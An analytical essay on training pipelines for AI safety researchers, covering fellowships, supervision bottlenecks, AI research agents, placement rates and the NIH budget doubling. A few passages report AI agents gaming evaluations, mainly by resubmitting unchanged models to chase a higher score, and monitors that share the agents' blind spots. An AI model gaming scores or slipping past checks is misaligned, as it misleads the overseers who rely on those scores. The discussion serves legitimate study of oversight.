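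Agents do much worse when they have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked the original authors to grade the results. One question, from researchers at UK AISI, was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs.

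The agents did all the engineering, but the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, then dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats rather than starting again, and finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

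Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own answers to the questions. Some of the lead researchers were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Even so, the results differed in part from what the team expected. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about the engineering, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

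In a later study, *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent do the job that people had done for Chen and colleagues, which was to build tests of AI research ability. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the test that the agent built alone, so the test was too easy to be useful. When a person gave the agent a one-sentence brief for a test about replies to peer reviewers, Opus 5 scored 83. When the person wrote a detailed specification and selected the sources, Opus 5 scored 66. For a second test, on avoiding dead-end research ideas, the detailed specification lowered the score only from 91 to 84. The comparison with 98 is rough, because there was only one unaided run and the agent chose its subject. But if a short brief achieves much less than a detailed one, directing an agent well will take up an expert's time.

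Research agents in everyday use at OpenAI also need a lot of human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The figure comes from OpenAI's own automated classification and covers all its research, not just alignment. It also doesn't distinguish tasks that needed a one-line correction from those that needed an afternoon of help.

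### The cost of checking

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, or about 25 hours per person per day. If people spend only three minutes checking each of those hours, checking takes them about 75 minutes a day. That is about six hours a week, the same time the senior in the earlier example spent supervising one junior.

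The time people need to review agents' work depends heavily on whether a score can rank it. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents wrote a short paper on each of 1,601 methods. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take a person about 400 hours, but with a leaderboard they could read only the best few. In contrast, Kirgis and colleagues needed experts to spend days grading.

Scores still need protection against cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 2.4% of the attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The monitor that approved the code and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating both ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they may have shared some blind spots.

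*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives several reasons to expect that agents' alignment research will be harder for people to check than human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file in a way that reveals to a model that it is being tested for hidden goals. Agents with the same weights tend to make the same errors, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement among ten people. The paper argues about future systems more than it measures present ones, but its argument is consistent with the trouble that agents have with open-ended questions.

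Checking also limits how much a senior can gain from faster agents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has already become the constraint on writing code at Anthropic. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people must still do a share s of the work, and agents do the rest k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

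With s = 0.2 and k = 10, the work goes 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could make it only five times faster. If agents' work is so hard to check that s rises to 0.4, the limit falls to 2.5 times. In that case, replacing two juniors with agents would reduce the team's output, because a senior and two equally productive juniors do three times the work of the senior alone.

Automated review could lower s. Anthropic estimates that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that people missed and that led to past incidents on its website. Reviewing an alignment argument is probably harder to automate than reviewing code.

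### Fewer juniors per senior

Agents can reduce m, the number of juniors each senior supervises, by doing juniors' work or by taking up seniors' time. Suppose agents do everything a senior would have given to one of two juniors. The senior still has time for a second junior but no longer needs one. Or suppose checking agents takes six of the 12 hours a week that the senior spends on supervision. The senior may still want a second junior but can't guide one. In both cases m falls from 2 to 1, and the growth rate in the model falls from 22% to 8% a year. A research manager could help restore the lost post only in the second case, where the senior lacks time.

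Agents may also reduce the time seniors spend supervising juniors. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. If agents answer routine questions, so that each junior needs four hours of a senior's time instead of six, a senior who had time for two juniors can guide three. Seniors who write less code could also spend the time they save on juniors, though they may not be required to.

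The table shows these cases alongside changes in T, the number of years a junior takes to become a senior. The model's other starting values are unchanged, so half of juniors become seniors and 5% of seniors leave each year.

| Effect of agents | Juniors per senior (m) | Years as a junior (T) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 22% |
| Agents replace one junior, or checking takes half the supervision time | 1 | 4 | 8% |
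| Agents answer routine questions | 3 | 4 | 38% |
| Juniors get less practice | 2 | 6 | 12% |
| Fewer juniors, with less practice | 1 | 6 | 3% |
| Juniors learn twice as fast | 2 | 2 | 57% |
| Fewer juniors, who learn twice as fast | 1 | 2 | 22% |

Employers expect m to fall. Hiring managers told MATS in late 2025 that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did. A senior engineer notices when an agent's code is badly designed and corrects it, while a junior often accepts code that the team must later rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Labs still wanted Iterators, who run many experiments quickly, but expected automation to largely replace those skills within a few years.

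These were forecasts, and most of the experiments described above came later. The shortage of beginner posts in mid-2026 doesn't show that the forecasts were right, because labs already preferred experienced Iterators in early 2024, when agents could do far less.

Spending on agents also leaves employers less money for juniors. In August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of model time a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year, which would pay nearly six juniors at $300,000 each. OpenAI presumably runs its own models for less than it charges customers, but a nonprofit has to pay the public price. An employer with a fixed grant may therefore hire fewer juniors even if its seniors have time for them.

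### How juniors would become supervisors

New staff at Anthropic usually start with tasks someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. With experience, they design their own approach to a goal, and the most senior people decide which problems to work on. According to Anthropic, Claude is best at carrying out well-specified work and worst at choosing goals. Agents are therefore most likely to take over the tasks beginners learn from. Claude completed one employee's experiment in a day or two with little help, and the employee said the result would have been mildly impressive from a junior colleague.

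If seniors give these tasks to agents, juniors may take longer to develop judgement, which would raise T, or fewer may develop it at all, which would lower p. Anthropic's study of its own staff, which surveyed 132 people and interviewed 53, gives an early sign of this. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, employees often took questions to Claude instead of colleagues, which left fewer opportunities for mentoring. A Deseret News opinion piece (2025) cited a senior engineer's remark that junior people were coming with questions less often. The piece also raised concerns about the long-term supply of senior talent. Anthropic said workplaces may need new approaches to learning and mentorship.

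It is hard to tell whether juniors asking seniors fewer questions is good or bad. A junior who asks Claude why a script crashed gets an answer at once and saves a senior ten minutes. But a senior who looked at the script might also have noticed that the experiment couldn't test what it was meant to test. OpenAI's empty office hours could be good or bad for the same reasons.

Agents could help juniors learn faster by letting them practise more. A junior who finishes four projects a year instead of two gets the same practice in half the time. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had much more computing power by then. Juniors who direct several agents also practise skills that supervisors need, such as defining tasks, spotting bad results and stopping projects that aren't working.

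Agents might even provide some mentoring. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Because the test only used moments when the person had gone wrong, it doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. But beginners need advice at such moments, before they waste a week.

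Running more experiments helps juniors learn faster only if they can tell which ones succeeded. On problems with good tests, they can check the scores. On open-ended questions, a junior with agents could produce 20 plausible papers like the two that Kirgis and colleagues' experts rejected, and learn little from them unless someone experienced explained what was wrong. Agents therefore seem most likely to help juniors learn the work that agents can already do, and least likely to speed up their development of the judgement that supervisors need. For now, agents probably ease the shortage of people to run experiments but worsen the shortage of supervisors.

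An employer may want to stop training juniors because agents can raise its output immediately, but the loss of future seniors can outweigh that gain within a few years. Suppose an employer has 100 seniors and 200 juniors, each doing one person's work, and agents let a senior without juniors do the work of five people. If it replaces all the juniors, its output rises at once from 300 people's work to 500. But with no one to promote, it has only 78 seniors after five years, doing the work of 389 people. If it had instead kept hiring juniors and used no agents, it would have 272 seniors and 544 juniors by then, doing the work of 816 people, and its output would have been higher than with agents alone after about two years. A sensible employer would use agents and keep training juniors.

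Better agents could change this result. The employer without juniors would stay ahead if each senior's output with agents grew by about 28% a year. The length of the tasks agents can complete is growing much faster than that, doubling roughly every four months by Anthropic's estimate. But if people must still do a fifth of the work, no senior can do more than five people's work, however good the agents become at the rest. The field could manage without new supervisors only if agents also learned to do the checking.

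An individual employer has less reason to worry about this than the field does, since rivals may hire away the people it trains. It can use agents to get more research done this year and hope to recruit senior staff whom others have trained.

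## What this means for training programs

Fellowships give newcomers some of the training that employers have little time to provide, but most can't offer a permanent job afterwards. The value of another place therefore depends on how many graduates are already looking for work, and on whether the program also adds something the field lacks, such as supervisors or employers.

### Graduates and openings

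The earlier ratio of 16 to 20 fellowship graduates for each new technical post left out the posts that open when people leave. If a tenth of the 604 FTEs in McAleese's count leave each year (an illustrative figure), another 60 posts open, for a total of 187. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, or about 12 per opening. The real ratio is surely lower, because not all graduates want a job yet and McAleese probably missed many jobs.

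In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine programs and found that 11.1% had done a further fellowship. The share was 6.9% at MATS and 20.2% at ERA, another selective program. The true figures may be higher, since Clay suspects people often leave less competitive fellowships off their profiles.

Others return to university. MATS reports that 22% of participants in its spring 2024 extension, which continues research after the main fellowship, were pursuing a PhD within five months. Subtracting 11% and 22% from the middle of the forecast leaves about 1,500 people looking for work. This only delays much of the competition, because people who finish a PhD or a second fellowship will want jobs later.

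The job count should be higher. It should include the roughly 500 FTEs at non-technical organisations, because some fellowships prepare people for policy work. One of McAleese's readers also inferred that his technical total should be 50% to 100% higher. Growth may have sped up in 2026, since Coefficient expected its AI giving to nearly triple. The table compares 1,500 graduates with fields of three sizes, assuming each field loses a tenth of its staff a year. The 40% growth rate is illustrative.

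| Size of the field | Growth per year | New posts | Replacements | Openings | Graduates per opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 (McAleese's count) | 21% | 231 | 110 | 341 | 4.4 |
| 1,650 (half as many again) | 26% | 429 | 165 | 594 | 2.5 |
| 2,200 (twice as many) | 40% | 880 | 220 | 1,100 | 1.4 |

Employers will fill many of these openings with experienced researchers, engineers and operations staff who never did a fellowship. If half go to such people, there are about three to nine graduates for each remaining opening. On that assumption, even the largest of these fields would have to more than double in a year to employ all 1,500 graduates. All of these numbers are rough, but graduates would probably still outnumber openings unless the field is much bigger, or growing much faster, than anyone has reported.

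Programs are also expanding. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes one of the largest fellowships in AI governance. The fellowship had 81 participants in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and about 100 were planned for 2026. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, and OpenAI started its own in September 2026.

### What placement rates measure

A gap of this size seems to conflict with MATS's report that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations in the field. Clay's rough estimate for all nine programs is also about 80%. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of working in AI safety.

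People can work in alignment without an employer. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, 78% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment work, with 49% working or interning somewhere and 29% doing research independently. In the spring 2024 extension, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but 33% were pursuing independent research and 17% had not found employment. A program can therefore have a high placement rate even when jobs are scarce, as long as someone pays for independent research.

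Early results may not last. If 80% of 2,250 graduates joined the field in one year, they would add 1,800 people to the 1,100 in McAleese's count. MATS is also unusually prestigious, and successful alumni are probably more likely to answer its surveys.

GovAI uses a stricter measure: about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields, including other parts of AI safety. These are mostly policy careers, so the figure is only a rough guide to alignment hiring. It is still more useful to an applicant than a rate that combines permanent jobs with six-month periods of independent research.

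The figures most favourable to fellowships come from Anthropic, which says that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellows program since early 2025 and that over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. If 150 had finished (Anthropic doesn't give the number), it hired more than 50, compared with the 40 FTEs McAleese counted there in 2025. This is good evidence that an employer with money and willing mentors can absorb newcomers faster than the supervision argument suggests. But Anthropic chooses its fellows and can watch them work for four months before hiring, and few nonprofits could pay 50 new people its salaries.

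### What one placement adds

Even an accurate placement rate overstates a program's effect if its graduates take posts that other good candidates would have filled. Suppose three posts are open and three candidates would do work worth 90, 80 and 70 units a year. All three are hired, for a total of 240. If a program then trains a fourth person whose work would be worth 100, employers hire her and the two best of the others, and the total rises to 270. The field gains only 30 units from her hiring because she displaces the candidate whose work would have been worth 70.

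Most graduates will have a smaller lead over the next candidate. A graduate whose work is worth 75 would add only 5 units by displacing the candidate whose work is worth 70. The gain can be negative, for example if a graduate whose work is worth 65 gets the post because a well-known mentor recommends him.

Of the 123 alumni who responded to a 2025 MATS survey, 32 credited the program with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills make a graduate more capable in a job. The other benefits may mainly help the graduate get the job, though a good reference can also help an employer pick the better candidate. The survey can't show how much of MATS's effect is displacement, because respondents chose to take part and gave their opinions about what helped them.

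The gain from a placement also depends on what the displaced person does next. If she does a PhD on alignment worth 20 units a year, the gain from placing the graduate worth 75 rises from 5 to 25. She might instead take a job that speeds up AI development. Clay estimated that about 30 of the fellows in his data (4.5%) worked at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams. Some may have useful influence there, but others may be building more capable models.

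Posts aren't completely fixed, since some graduates create them. Let A be the value of the graduate's work, B the value of the displaced candidate's work, and f the average number of extra posts that each placement creates. If candidates like the displaced one fill those posts,

gain = A − (1 − f)B

With A = 75, B = 70 and f = 0, the gain is 5 units. If one placement in ten creates an extra post (f = 0.1), the gain rises to 12 units (75 − 0.9 × 70). A small effect on the number of posts can therefore matter more than a modest improvement in the quality of candidates.

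Founders are the clearest example. In the earlier illustration, ten founders among 100 alumni created 25 posts. At 70 units each, these posts are worth 1,750 units. If 70 other alumni take existing posts and each adds 5 units, they contribute 350 units in total. Even if only a fifth of the founders' posts exist because of the program, those five posts add as much as the other 70 placements combined.

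Nobody seems to have measured any of this. Clay lists the share of fellows who would have entered AI safety anyway as an open question, and says several fellowship leaders badly want the answer. A program could learn a lot by comparing its weakest successful applicants with its strongest rejected ones a few years later. But to measure displacement, it would also have to find out whom employers would have hired instead.

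### The doubling of the NIH budget

Funding and trainee numbers in American medical research both grew rapidly around 2000. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015). The size and speed of the increase surprised researchers, so few could have planned for it.

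The money created work quickly. The number of grants awarded per year rose from 7,080 in 1995–98 to 10,393 in 2003, and applications rose from 24,355 to 34,710. Applicants' chance of success stayed at about 30%. This counts against the premise that extra money is slow to create posts, at least in a mature field that already has thousands of experienced research leaders.

But many of the new jobs were temporary. Admissions to biomedical PhD programs grew by 23% in five years, but those students took about six years to graduate. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, report that laboratories filled the immediate need largely with postdocs from abroad, and that permanent faculty posts did not increase to match. Medical schools did expand their PhD faculty by 48% between 1993 and 2004, according to *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral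 fellows*. The two findings are compatible if many of the new faculty had no permanent funding. *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (The Finch and Pea, 2012) explains that universities hired many people on "soft money", meaning their salaries depended on winning grants.

Hur and colleagues compared biomedical postdocs with postdocs in other fields, before and after the budget grew. The extra money was associated with about six more months in the latest postdoc, but no significant change in papers or conference presentations per person. The longer stays suggest that many people used the money to wait for a permanent job. US citizens stayed about eight months longer without publishing more, while foreigners with permanent residency published about 44% more without staying significantly longer. The steady output is mildly reassuring about supervision, though paper counts don't measure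 whether the postdocs were learning to lead research.

NIH spending then stopped growing, and by 2007 it had fallen by 10.9% after inflation, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen in Issues in Science and Technology. The success rate for R01 grants, which fund a researcher's own project, dropped from over 30% at the start of the doubling to 20% in 2006, partly because grants got bigger. The average R01 budget rose from $247,000 a year in 1998 to $388,000 in 2009.

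Competition for NIH research project grants kept getting worse. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* compares the five years to 2003 with the five years to 2015. The number of applicants rose from about 60,000 to nearly 90,000, while the number who won a grant stayed near 27,500, so the share who succeeded fell from about 46% to 31%.

Students responded to the money available when they enrolled rather than to the jobs they would find after graduating. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that each additional NIH-funded student place brought in about one additional new student the same year. From 2006 on, new biomedical PhDs generally outnumbered new jobs in related fields. *The writing on the wall* describes universities making a similar mistake by hiring and building as if the growth would continue.

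Alignment could suffer a milder version of this without any cut in funding. A field that grows by 21% a year and loses 10% of its staff has annual openings equal to 31% of its staff. If growth stops, openings fall to 10%, a drop of two thirds, even if nobody is laid off. Programs that planned for continued growth will then train three times as many people as employers need.

Fellowships last months rather than years, so their directors can reduce the next intake sooner than PhD programs can when hiring slows. Their graduates also lose less time if they can't find a research job, and many can find well-paid work elsewhere in AI. Fellowships may also avoid a problem in medical research, where laboratories rely on students and postdocs to do the experiments, so every new grant tends to create training places whether or not permanent jobs will follow. Fellowship directors can set the number of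 places separately from research grants.

Some of the trouble in medical research also began long before the doubling. The Wilson Quarterly (2009) reports that scientists aged 35 or under received 22% of grants in 1980 and 3% in 2005. That decline took 25 years, so the doubling can't explain most of it.

### Changing the size and form of fellowships

After the NIH's experience, four prominent biomedical scientists proposed training fewer PhD students. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* reports that about 30 scientific leaders who considered their plan agreed on the problems but not on the solutions, and that the proposal to train fewer students was especially controversial. Offering fewer alignment fellowships would save money and spare some people a disappointing job search, but it would ease the limit on supervision only if mentors used the freed time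 to supervise employees. At MATS, where far more people offer to mentor than the program can use, many mentors may have no employee to supervise.

Longer fellowships make better use of a fixed amount of mentoring when posts are scarce. A program with 100 places can take 400 people a year for three months each or 200 people for six months. If employers hire 100 people either way, the shorter program leaves 300 without a post and the longer one leaves 100. Those who get posts after six months also need less training on the job, which shortens T in the supervision model. But the longer program tries out only half as many people, so it will probably find fewer exceptional ones.

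The evidence for longer programs is mostly employers' complaint that three months is too short to judge whether someone can work independently. The fact that some fellows do a second program is weak evidence, because some people may just need six months to change careers, as one of Clay's readers suggested. Current programs vary a lot in length. MATS's autumn 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks, Anthropic's lasts four months and OpenAI's nearly five. GovAI also gives some researchers one-year posts, which 15 people held in 2025, and has kept several on afterwards. Nobody seems to have compared how similar people fare after programs of different lengths.

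The four-week trials that some employers suggested to MATS would ease a different constraint, employers' inability to recognise good people. Only three trials fit into a 12-week fellowship, so to assess four or five times as many candidates, as employers hoped, mentors would have to take more people at once or leave shorter gaps between groups. Fellows would also produce less research. A trial adds a researcher if the employer would otherwise have left the post empty. If the employer would have filled it anyway, the trial only changes who gets the job, for instance by showing that the candidate at 80 units is better than the one at 70. No program has reported testing this.

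The standard mentor evaluations that MATS proposed have the same purpose, cost much less, and would make mentors' judgements easier to compare. But mentors want their fellows to get jobs, so they may rate them too generously. Asking a mentor to rank a fellow among everyone they have supervised might be more informative than another score out of ten. Programs could then ask employers a year later whether the assessment was right.

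Programs could also share what they learn about applicants they reject. Zurek suggests letting applicants who narrowly miss a place go straight to the interview stage at similar programs, or keeping a common database of promising people. Either change would reduce the time programs spend reading applications and might fill some of the empty fellowship places, but it would not create jobs for those fellows.

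### Training managers and using outside supervisors

A program can do more about the shortage of supervision by training research managers than by training more junior applicants, who don't make room for anyone else. In the earlier example, each research manager made room for five more juniors, provided there was money to pay them.

There is better evidence that managers are scarce, mainly from Kidd and employers, than that a short program can produce them. MATS assigned two FTEs to research management in London during its spring 2024 extension, but has not published a comparison with fellows who had no research manager. GovAI's experience suggests that managers may help an organisation grow. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, while it also enlarged its operations team and promoted someone to research manager. It planned to hire another research manager and expand the research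 team by 25% to 50% in 2026. The 2025 growth was much faster than the 21% McAleese estimated for technical organisations, but GovAI studies policy, and many of its new researchers held one-year posts. Its spending also nearly doubled, so management can't explain all of the growth.

Experienced people from other fields could fill some of these jobs. For summer 2026, GovAI planned a fellowship track for people with experience in areas such as operations, research management, communications or fundraising. They would spend three months on a practical project while learning about AI governance and meeting people in the field. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders that autumn. Both tracks address a shortage that employers report, but they are too new to have shown results. 80,000 Hours says experienced managers will become more useful as organisations give more work to AI, because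 someone has to coordinate teams of people and AI agents.

Paying for mentors' time relieves the limit on supervision more directly. If a senior researcher earns $450,000 a year and needs half their time to supervise three juniors, the supervision costs $225,000 a year, or $75,000 per junior. That is much less than a junior's salary in the earlier examples. But the money doesn't add another senior researcher, so the team loses half of this one's research.

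Paying for supervision would probably help more after a fellowship than during it, because researchers already volunteer to guide fellows for a few months. A funder could pay an employer for a graduate's salary and supervision for two years. This would ease shortages of both money and supervision, and it might also get around a limit on headcount if the graduate stayed on the training program's payroll. Anthropic's hiring record shows that an employer will invest its researchers' time when it can keep the people they train, but not whether an outside payment would persuade a small nonprofit to do the same.

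Universities and ordinary companies can provide positions and supervision outside the alignment field. A professor can teach experimental methods without knowing much about alignment, and a software company can teach someone to work on a large, unfamiliar codebase. According to MATS, the lab jobs that turn safety research into finished systems require senior engineering skills that people usually gain over years in industry. For those jobs, three years at an ordinary company may prepare someone better than several more fellowships.

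Other fields already rely on such routes. Many security workers learned security while working in IT jobs. Among an elite group of medical research postdocs from 1992 to 1994, more ended up in industry than in tenured academic research. This shows that industry can absorb trained scientists, but it doesn't show that they keep working on the problems they trained for.

The main risks for alignment are that people placed elsewhere lose interest, or return without a reference that employers trust. Programs could reduce both by keeping an alignment researcher involved. If a university or company supplies most of the supervision and the alignment mentor spends one hour a week with each junior instead of six, a senior researcher with 12 hours a week for mentoring can help 12 juniors instead of two. GovAI already lends some of its researchers to institutions such as the British government's technology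 department and the OECD, which gives them experience that a research organisation can't provide. A similar arrangement with universities and companies seems well worth trying.

### The case for training a surplus

Bergal's argument for bringing more people into the field, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, starts with the claim that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety can almost double their own lifetime impact. Bergal says this depends on how valuable a person's own work would have been and how easily they can persuade others. If posts are limited, the gain also depends on whether the friend fills a post that would otherwise have gone to someone just as good.

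A better argument for training more people is that a few researchers may be far more productive than the rest, as Kokotajlo suspected. Suppose that one graduate in 200 does the work of 20 ordinary researchers, and that the other 199 are no better than the people they displace. If employers recognise the exceptional graduate and hire them in place of an ordinary researcher, training 200 more people adds the work of 19 researchers without adding a post. MATS's autumn fellowship offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 per person over ten weeks. Two hundred places would cost $6 million before housing, travel, staff and mentoring. That is about as much as 20 salaries of $300,000 for one year, whereas the exceptional researcher might work for decades.

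That calculation depends on how common such people are and whether employers would notice them, and nobody knows either. If employers missed half of them, the average gain would fall by half. The flat mentor ratings at MATS are discouraging, though a single rating out of ten may be a poor way to identify someone worth 20 others.

A surplus of trained people could also be useful if the new money creates many jobs at once. This is a fairly weak argument for training more beginners now, because a fellowship takes only a few months and programs could expand when the jobs appear. The argument is much stronger for people who can supervise, because anyone who will be a senior researcher in 2030 needs to start learning well before then. Universities and companies can train some of them even if alignment employers have no room.

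Zurek makes the most cautious version of the argument, that new programs would still do a lot of good if they recruited more senior people or filled specific gaps. A program for ordinary junior researchers has to rely on finding exceptional people or founders, and its other graduates bear much of the loss if it fails. After the NIH doubling, official advisers recommended that universities give prospective students better information about where graduates end up. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers. Fellowships could use such records to publish how many graduates, one year later, have a long-term job, a temporary grant, a place at university or no work, so that applicants can decide whether the chance of a job is worth several months of their time.
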